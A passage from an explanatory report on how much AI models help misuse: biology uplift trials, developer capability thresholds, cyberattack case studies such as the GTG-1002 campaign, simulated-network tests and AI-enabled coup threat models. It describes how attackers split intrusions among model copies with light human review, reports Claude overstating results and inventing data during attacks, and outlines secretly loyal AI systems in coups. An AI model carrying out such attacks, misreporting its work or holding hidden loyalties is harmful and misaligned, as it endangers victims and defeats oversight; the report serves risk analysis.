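Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and other papers have repeated the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was between three and four times as high with models, which is still a far larger improvement than any in the laboratory trial.

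Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison favors the novices if they took longer.

The only set on which models brought no gain was one where everyone received the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 58%, and the group with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit on other sets came from finding the right literature, which the paper made unnecessary here. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate the result, so it is only weak evidence that uplift could shrink for people who already have good sources.

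On several problem sets, the models did better alone than with a novice. In one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using models averaged 25%. Most participants tried to check the answers they received, but many must have rejected good answers or accepted bad ones. When people using models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. Splitting a project depends on an operator who can recognise a sound result, and these novices often couldn't. Less human involvement might therefore have helped them with on-screen problems, at least where the model could do the whole problem.

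A more recent trial found that AI helped less. The AI company Reflection tested whether novices could write a better plan for a hypothetical biological weapon with its new model than with Kimi K3, an existing model. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. It also says that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the trial is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion. No one tried any of the plans in a laboratory, but Reflection says that it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

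### Why a bench is harder than a screen

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two large studies and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The obvious explanation is that some laboratory skills are physical, and people usually learn them by watching someone else. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people who had models came to see them as less useful, while people who didn't became more convinced that models would have helped.

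Practical skill can't be the whole explanation. Specialists had expected beginners to struggle with the easiest core task because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. In a harder task, much of the trouble was in choosing materials. The models often recommended the wrong ones. People who used the models made their first requests sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right materials. An expert would have caught many of these errors before ordering anything.

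Errors also set a novice back more in a laboratory than in an on-screen test, where a wrong answer loses only that question. A laboratory mistake may not show for days, and by then it can be hard to tell which step caused it. The novice may describe the problem wrongly to the model and get a sensible answer to the wrong question. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better in the easiest core task, which fits the idea that they were limited by what they asked and how they used the replies.

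The effect of time is harder to judge. The laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, compared with at most 13 for an on-screen problem, but they needed many of those hours for physical work and failed attempts. The model group was further along at most stages when the eight weeks ended. With another two months, more of them might have finished, or they might have stayed stuck at the same hard steps as the other participants.

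Part of the contrast also comes from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each problem, whereas the main laboratory measure required success in three tasks. Suppose three independent tasks each had a 40% success rate, and a model raised each rate to 50%. The share of people who completed all three would rise from 6.4% to 12.5%, or from about five people to about ten in a group of 77. Chance could easily hide a difference of that size. When each task is scored separately, the laboratory results lean towards the models, but much less than the on-screen results do.

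### What developers conclude

Developers can't wait for a laboratory trial of every model, so many set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require extra safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use an existing type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the very few specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing a new weapon of this kind.

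In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had passed CB-1. The model gave specific, usable information that could save even experts substantial time, so as a precaution Anthropic chose to treat it as having CB-1 capabilities and to protect it accordingly. None of the biological evaluations that Anthropic listed for the model was a laboratory trial, so the CB-1 judgement doesn't show that novices with Mythos 5 succeed at laboratory work. That judgement and the weak results of Hong and colleagues can therefore both be right, especially as the models are a year apart.

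Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models. Its testers found that the model could not replace most forms of world-class expertise, because it was too weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors. Anthropic still thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of success, and that it might already replace the best specialists in a few areas.

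The later assessments reached the same result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, puts that model at CB-1 and below CB-2. In September, Anthropic again placed its newest top model, Mythos 5.1, between the two levels, with some uncertainty.

### Whether novel weapons need a longer horizon

Help with a known weapon could in principle come through short questions and answers, because someone has made the weapon before and a person can ask about each step in turn. A new weapon would take research, and there are good reasons to think that research depends more on sustained ability, because nobody can write out the steps in advance. Each result changes the next question, and someone has to remember why earlier attempts failed. This closely resembles METR's description of a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system.

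Anthropic based its CB-2 judgement partly on the model's inability to recover from critical errors. If Ord's account of the time horizon is right, a model with this weakness will also do badly on long tasks. Testers in Anthropic's chemical evaluations noticed a related weakness in Mythos 5, which tended to lose track of constraints over long sessions. Progress on either problem would probably both lengthen a model's horizon and bring it closer to CB-2.

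By contrast, the CB-2 threshold concerns a team that can keep the records, run the experiments and decide what to try next, but lacks a particular specialist. The team would want that specialist's judgement, which it could get in conversation, and an hour on the phone each week might be enough. A model that gave good enough advice could fill the same role without working unattended for long. Anthropic's own tests take this form. In one, five teams each combined a biologist, a person with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. Another paired six biologists with skilled users for 16 hours on a protective task, to see whether they could match leading specialists.

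The second answer fits the definition better. In an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR observed that most of Anthropic's case that the model is below CB-2 rests on its poor strategic judgement, lack of expert-level ideas and badly calibrated technical advice, all found in tests run with people. Working for longer doesn't necessarily fix any of these weaknesses. In METR's November update, models that could do long tasks still designed no useful tests. Error recovery is the exception, so a long horizon is probably more relevant to CB-2 than to CB-1. How much more is unknown, because none of the trials described here compared models that differ only in horizon.

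### Scientists who used Claude

Records of actual use show how models help trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five biological cases in which the company had concerns about the research and closed accounts. All involved working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and the research could have led to treatments or protective measures as well as weapons, so these are cases of worrying use rather than established misuse.

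In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about designing studies, analyzing data and writing up results. The project was long, but the work proceeded in short steps, and an expert could judge each one. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic estimated that their help was limited and mainly clerical. It noted that neither model could do biology research tasks at an expert level, and estimated that one of its more capable models would have helped substantially more.

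Another case was closer to handing over a whole job. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. A scientist would presumably need days to write one. A longer horizon can clearly save a biologist work at a desk, as it saves the curator work on her website, but people would still have to carry out the proposed experiments.

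Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It chose the five published cases because they were notable, so they can't be treated as typical. There was no comparison group, and Anthropic estimated how much Claude helped from its own reading of the conversations.

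## Cyberattacks: how much attackers leave to the model

People in the biology trials had to do the laboratory work themselves, however good the model was, but breaking into a computer network involves no laboratory work. With suitable software, a model can both explain the steps and carry them out, so an attacker can ask for advice, hand over one step at a time, or leave the model running for hours. Developers' records of misuse give some idea of which option attackers choose.

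### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified 13,873 actions using a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The catalogue groups these methods into 14 broad activities, from scouting a target to causing the final damage.

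Of these accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network the attacker had already entered. Most of these people seem to have wanted help preparing, and then either attacked without the model or never attacked. An operator can test the software and ask the model to fix it if it fails, so this kind of help doesn't require a model that can work unattended for long.

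However, the study records what people used Claude for, not how long it worked between instructions. Four in five accounts used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs over many steps. Some of these users may have asked for a whole program at once and come back when it was ready. So the figures show that most of the misuse was preparatory, but only suggest that it took place in short exchanges.

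Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person seemed to pose, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Using Claude to move through networks was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low or moderate skill asking for help during live intrusions.

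One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had the maximum score of 100. It used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The researchers think the group stood out for its software, which chained the stages of an attack together so the model could move from one to the next with little human help. They expect such software to become the main difference between dangerous and ordinary attackers as more people use models during live intrusions.

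The score has serious limits as evidence about harm. Anthropic designed it to rank accounts by how concerning they are, and it doesn't measure damage done or predict whether an attack will succeed. It also counts the model's contribution, so people who had the model act inside a live network would tend to score higher almost by definition. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%.

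The sample is also biased. All 832 accounts belonged to one company's customers, and the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done. Someone who asked only two careful questions would probably not be included. Brief misuse may therefore be even more common than these figures suggest, though nobody can say how much harm it leads to.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

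Anthropic detected the group GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scouting, breaking in and collecting data.

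The group's operators chose the targets. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, gave these to separate copies of Claude, tracked the results and controlled when the next phase began. A person had to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen login details to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to take. Claude also kept written records, so an operation could stop and resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened.

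Anthropic gives two examples of how time was divided between Claude and a human operator. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a way into a system, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours collecting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter stretches of work, a person spent 3 to 6 minutes for every 100 minutes Claude worked. Anthropic puts the human share of the whole effort higher, at 10 to 20%. The two examples each illustrate one phase, so they may not be typical of the campaign.

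Both sides of the argument about time horizons can cite this case. The attack was split into short tasks, and people made the most important decisions, much as the curator decides what goes into her website. But she tests every piece and joins the pieces herself, whereas GTG-1002 left both jobs mostly to software and the model. The objection that attackers don't have the patience for hundreds of small requests is correct for this group, which automated the requests.

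Claude's four-hour unattended runs don't imply a four-hour horizon, because much of the work would count under METR's definition as short tasks done many times. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, far more than a person could type or read. Some of the work did depend on earlier discoveries, which the group's software and Claude's own notes carried forward.

GTG-1002 could also tolerate many failures. The curator needs one particular website to work, but an attacker with 30 targets may be satisfied with a few. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 30 would be about 96%. A model that is much too unreliable for a single important job can therefore still be useful to an attacker who doesn't mind which targets fail. Having many targets doesn't help an attacker who wants only one ministry's files.

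Claude's unreliability still slowed the group down, because the operators had to check its claims. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operator's reviews were probably better at controlling what Claude did next than at finding everything it had got wrong. A few minutes is enough to check whether a stolen password works, but not to go back over four hours of work, and the operator was reviewing a summary that Claude had written. A false claim of success would usually come to light at the next step, but the operator might never learn of an opportunity that Claude had missed.

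Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. If the operators also worked by hand or with another company's model, Claude's share of the whole campaign was smaller than 80 to 90%. It is also unclear how to measure a share of effort when Claude makes thousands of requests and the operators make a few important decisions.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, accepts that the case was significant but doubts that it was typical. The case was one of the first of its kind, and the group probably had a state's backing and so was not short of money or skill. CSIS considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies more representative. In that breach, a single capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to speed up the work across hundreds of servers but directed every stage. The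 breach shows how much one person can do with a model while supervising it closely.

### Close direction and repeated loops

An extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed a month before detecting GTG-1002 involved more human direction. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

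How closely the criminal directed the work is less certain than later summaries imply. In its August report, Anthropic said that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how to word the demands. In November, it said that people had still been very much in the loop in this case, in contrast to GTG-1002. Both descriptions can be true if the criminal gave frequent general instructions and let Claude choose how to carry them out. Anthropic published a breakdown of the time for GTG-1002 but not for this case, so the comparison rests on the company's judgement.

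The extortion campaign involved more human direction than GTG-1002, yet it may have affected 17 organisations, while GTG-1002 broke into only a handful. We can't tell from these numbers which method works better, because the criminal looked for easy targets and the espionage group chose prominent organisations that were presumably better defended. But the extortion campaign shows that an attacker can do serious harm without leaving the model unattended for as long as GTG-1002 did.

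The September 2026 report that contained the biology cases describes a third arrangement. GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The campaign was long, but much of the work consisted of short jobs that the group's software repeated automatically. For example, one loop checked whether defenders had detected any of the group's programs and replaced the detected ones.

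This kind of loop needs neither a long horizon nor a person at each step. Software can check whether the last attempt worked, and the model tries again if it didn't. The Towers of Hanoi experiment divided the work in a similar way, although its software compared the model's answers with one another, while GTG-20006's software checked whether they worked. The people in GTG-20006 mainly revised the instructions that controlled the loops, and they chose every target. A few jobs, such as collecting files from accounts the group had taken over, ran on a schedule with no human involvement.

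The length of the campaign is therefore a poor guide to what the model could do alone, since a ten-minute loop can run every day for six months. Anthropic doesn't say how long the loops took, so they could have included difficult tasks, but the model could have done everything in the account without having to stay on track through a single long task.

Other attackers in the same report left more to the model. Anthropic describes systems that scouted, broke into and stole from several victims at once for hours or days, with little supervision. It says GTG-1002's approach has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download similar software. These findings weaken CSIS's earlier conclusion that autonomous attacks are mostly an aspiration. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to profit from them.

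These cases, like the biology cases in the same report, are notable rather than typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how many attackers work this way. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but they include no information about unattended hours, and the most recent date from March 2026. The share of misuse that now involves long unattended runs is not publicly known.

In Anthropic's view, autonomy makes an operation larger, faster and cheaper, but severity depends on many other things, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. These break-ins are direct evidence against the claim that misuse requires a model that can work alone for long. They don't show how much an attacker gains from such a model, since the same person might have used the hours it saved to reach more victims.

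### A simulated attack with no operator

Tests can measure what a model does alone more directly than investigations that reconstruct it from an attacker's account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it. The model starts with access to the network and must take control of all of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

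AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

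If the hazard rate is constant, as Ord assumes, a 30% chance of completing a 20-hour task implies a horizon of about 11 or 12 hours, and a 60% chance implies about 27. Because there were few attempts, the first figure could reasonably be anything from 5 to 32 hours. Both figures also depend on a single network and on AISI's estimate of how long a person would take, so they are only rough illustrations.

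The failed attempts are relevant to splitting. If the ten attempts averaged 22 steps and three of them completed all 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18. A skilled operator might have been able to get the model past the point where it got stuck. AISI ran the models without such help, so its results don't measure how often a supervised attack would succeed, but there is no obvious reason the rate would be lower.

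An attacker who can't tell why a model is stuck can sometimes pay for it to keep trying. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks. Each doubling of the computing power used while the model worked added roughly the same amount of progress through the attacks, with no sign of levelling off.

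Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, whether the attacker splits up the task or leaves the model to work unattended. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Outside a test, an alarm can lead defenders to shut the attacker out, and the model can't fix that by retrying the step. A person who reviews the work every few hours may find out too late, so more frequent checks could be worthwhile even with a capable model.

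### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI and others have applied METR's method to shorter security tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. Sean Peters published the first estimate, which measured the best models of mid-2025. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI uses its own tasks and a stricter success rate of 80%. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, that involved 291 tasks and ten security professionals.

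| Measured by | Models | Chance of success | Task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best models of mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months |

These lengths don't form a single trend. Sonnet 4.5 came out only a few months after the models that Peters tested, yet its horizon at 80% is longer than theirs at 50%, even though the 50% standard should be easier to meet. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI to estimate how long people would take, so his figure is the least reliable. The doubling times agree better, because each comes from comparing models on the same set of tasks.

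AISI's own estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, which puts it at the limit of what these tasks can measure. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

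The budget for a task affects a model's cyber horizon as much as a new generation of models does. Lyptus Research put GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and at 10.5 hours with ten million. AISI limits the models it tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and says that this understates what they can do. The cyber horizon of an attacker's model therefore depends on how much the attacker is willing to spend.

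Short horizons evidently did not prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025. The extortion campaign took place at about the time Peters was measuring horizons in minutes, and Anthropic detected GTG-1002 about two weeks before it released Sonnet 4.5. Even if these measurements were several times too low, models of that period were far from able to complete a 20-hour attack alone. Peters thought both cases were consistent with models that had short horizons and were brittle but improving. The attackers succeeded by directing the model, building software around it and tolerating failures.

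### Trials of people attacking with AI help

The cases can't establish uplift, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without a model. To address this, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at RAND that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks, each a series of connected questions. Half of them could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

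The results resemble those of the biology laboratory trial. Most differences between people with and without models were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the two harder attacks. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with models, but that result could also be due to chance.

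Models helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think that the help gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but did less for the later steps. An attack made of connected steps is hard to split into separate requests, because the operator has to understand each result well enough to ask for the next one. After getting started, these novices often couldn't keep going. Refusals also slowed people down, and half of those with models had at least one request refused.

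RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models with much less human involvement. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They gave simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a program hung. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had up to eight hours with a chatbot and almost never solved the harder challenges.

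This is the best evidence so far that a model's ability to work alone can matter for misuse. People without security skills could not link the steps of these attacks, even with a good adviser. When a model linked the steps itself, the attacks no longer required a person who could. By April 2026, this skill had become much less important, at least on undefended systems.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how long the models could work unattended. The newer models presumably knew more about security and reasoned better, which would also have helped someone who asked for one step at a time. They could also run commands and see the results directly, instead of relying on a person to copy them into a chat. The researchers also ran the models themselves. They infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, which seems plausible, but they didn't test this with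 novices. A better experiment would give the new models to two similar groups of novices, one using them as chatbots and the other letting them work unattended.

In a large cybersecurity contest, by contrast, experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The organiser, cybersecurity training provider Hack The Box, compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that didn't. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and Hack The Box analysed its own data.

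CSIS reports a similar judgement from the security company CrowdStrike, which expects attackers with moderate resources to benefit most. These attackers know enough to check and use a model's output but have lacked the staff to work quickly. This fits the arithmetic of splitting tasks into steps, in which an operator who can recognise a failed step can accomplish much with a weak model. It fits RAND's second study less well, because the newer models needed hardly any checking on those challenges. As models improve, skill probably matters less against simple, undefended targets but stays useful for longer where a mistake has serious consequences or is hard to notice.

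### Estimating uplift stage by stage

Risk models offer a way to combine this scattered evidence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, each for a different type of attacker and target. Most of the main authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. In simplified form, each model calculates

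expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success depends on getting through every stage the attack requires. The researchers first estimated each quantity for attackers with little or no AI, using past cases and threat reports. They then estimated how each would change if attackers had models with particular scores on two sets of security tasks. Nine security experts did this for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts made the estimates for the other eight. A computer simulation then drew many possible values for each quantity to show how uncertain the total was.

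The time horizon could affect several of these calculations, although it isn't an input to them. A model that makes fewer mistakes raises the chance of success, and one that needs less supervision leaves the attacker time for more attempts. Help with a single hard stage can matter more than either. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the attacker gets through four of them 90% of the time but the fifth only 20% of the time. The chance of completing the attack is about 13%. Raising the four easy stages to 99% brings it to 19%, while raising the hard one to 60% brings it to 39%. If a short exchange with a knowledgeable model solves the hard stage, the attacker gains more from that exchange than from a model that reliably does everything else.

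In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available in 2025 increased the estimated harm. No one factor explained most of the increase. More attackers, more attempts, a better chance of success and greater damage all contributed, in proportions that differed between types of attack. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, because the uncertainty is so large. The calculations are weakest on the numbers of attackers and attempts, because the experts disagreed much more about these than about chances of success.

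The sources also disagree about which stages benefit most. Murray and colleagues estimate the largest uplift for getting into a system, running the attacker's programs there and causing the final damage. RAND's novices gained most at the beginning of an attack. The banned accounts mostly used Claude for preparation, and causing damage made up only 2.8% of their recorded actions. Part of the explanation is that attackers may ask for help with tools because it's convenient, even if they could have managed without it, so frequent use doesn't necessarily mean the help was important. The estimates also depend on guesses about how test scores translate into real attacks, and nobody has checked those guesses against what attackers later achieved.

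*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, finds that most AI companies' own rules include two kinds of capability threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out an attack from beginning to end with little or no human involvement. The rules generally contain little about skilled, well-funded attackers such as GTG-1002, a group that left most of the work to the model but kept the important decisions for itself.

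## What longer horizons add: more targets and fewer accomplices

The share of the work an attacker must do personally in each attack limits how many attacks one person can run. If that share is f, a job that would take an unaided person 100 hours takes 100f hours of the operator's time, so the operator can finish at most 1/f times as many jobs in the same time. If people supplied 10 to 20% of the effort in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, as Anthropic estimated, each operator could have done the work of at most five to ten people.

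Most of this gain comes from running several jobs at once. A single job speeds up less because the operator's share of the work takes as long as before, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If the operator does 10% of the work and the model does the rest ten times as fast as a person would, the job finishes only about five times sooner. To get the full factor of ten, the operator has to start other jobs while the model works. The saved labour is therefore easier to use for attacking more targets than for attacking one target faster.

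### When review is the bottleneck

A longer horizon reduces the operator's share of the work, but not below what reviewing requires. If the museum curator needs 6 minutes to read through each hour's worth of work, a 40-hour website takes her 4 hours to read even when the model makes no mistakes, so her share can't fall below 10%. Five hundred websites would take her 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

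An attacker can escape this limit by not reading the results. Suppose someone has 40 hours a week and wants to run jobs the size of the website. If they read everything, they have time for ten jobs, of which perhaps nine succeed. If they spend 6 minutes starting each job and then ignore it, they have time for 400, which produces more successes if over 2.25% of them work. Under Ord's constant hazard, a model reaches that success rate when its horizon is about 7 hours. Under METR's flatter curve, a horizon of a few minutes would be enough, so the threshold is very uncertain. Under either curve, though, a longer horizon makes it more worthwhile to stop checking.

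This works only if one target is as good as another and a failed attempt doesn't alert someone who can stop the next. The attacker also needs an easy way to find out which attempts worked. In fraud, the money arrives when an attempt works, but a spy who steals files from 400 offices has to find out whether any of the files matter.

Even when labour is no longer scarce, an audience may still be hard to reach. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh whose software produced at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 invented news stories in support of a political party, with very little human oversight. Another program queued the finished videos for publication. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels, but no evidence that they had reached a wider audience.

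### Fraud and persuasion

A scam conversation consists of short messages, so a model can carry one on with little ability to work through a long task. The usual obstacle to running thousands of these conversations has been the cost of paying people to conduct them.

A case in the same report shows how far a company can now reduce its need for accomplices. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and the apps charged users who wanted to keep talking. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time. Matching that output would have taken about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours a day, every day of the two weeks.

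The studio still needed paid staff to make video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Another model suggested replies for these workers to send. The 1/f limit still applied to the video calls, but it hardly applied to the messages, which nobody had to approve. Anthropic doesn't say how much money users lost, so the size of the operation is clearer than the harm it did.

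Inexpensive messages are of little use unless they persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI's persuasiveness in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

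The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The models shifted opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | The models' lead, in points |
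|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Models held to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which helps a fraudster, who has no reason to spend time checking facts.

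In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had long raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

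Per conversation, a model was about one and a half times as effective as an elite debater and three times as effective as a canvasser. The gain in the number of people reached is far larger. One canvasser would need about 5,800 hours, or roughly three working years, to hold 14-minute conversations with 25,000 people, while a model can hold them all in an afternoon if someone pays for the computing. Hackenburg and colleagues think that reaching more people can matter more for mass persuasion than improving each message. But their participants were paid to take part and could give away a pound at most. People who are asked for their savings may be much harder to persuade.

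### One severe attack

An attacker who wants a single catastrophic result has less use for hundreds of targets. The hardest step is usually the main obstacle, and saved labour helps with it only if the attacker can use the time to try again. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty tries succeeds is about 64%, compared with about 2% if each try has a 0.1% chance. A failure that uses up scarce material or attracts the police may rule out even a second try.

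Anthropic's report describes a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers and gave several copies of the model separate jobs. It fired a rocket in a field test, which appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon. Claude had saved them a lot of programming, but after the test, a correct explanation of the failure would have helped them more than further hours of unattended work, and they could have asked for one in a short conversation.

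Saving labour can also help a severe attack stay secret, because fewer people have to know about it. Suppose each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of going to the police. A plot with twenty accomplices then has a 36% chance of staying secret, and a plot with three has an 86% chance. Real accomplices influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. An attacker might prefer a model for this reason even when human helpers are easy to find and cheap to hire.

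### Replacing the people a coup depends on

Seizing power over a country takes the sustained cooperation of thousands of people. According to a summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), even dictators rely on others, because an army needs personnel and a government needs civil servants. Any of these people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or warn the public. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing these people's work.

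The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. *AI-enabled coups*, an outline from Forethought, which also published the report, lists three dangers. The leaders of an institution could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that the systems appear to serve everyone until the coup. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them against rivals who have nothing comparable. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and coups could also happen in established democracies.

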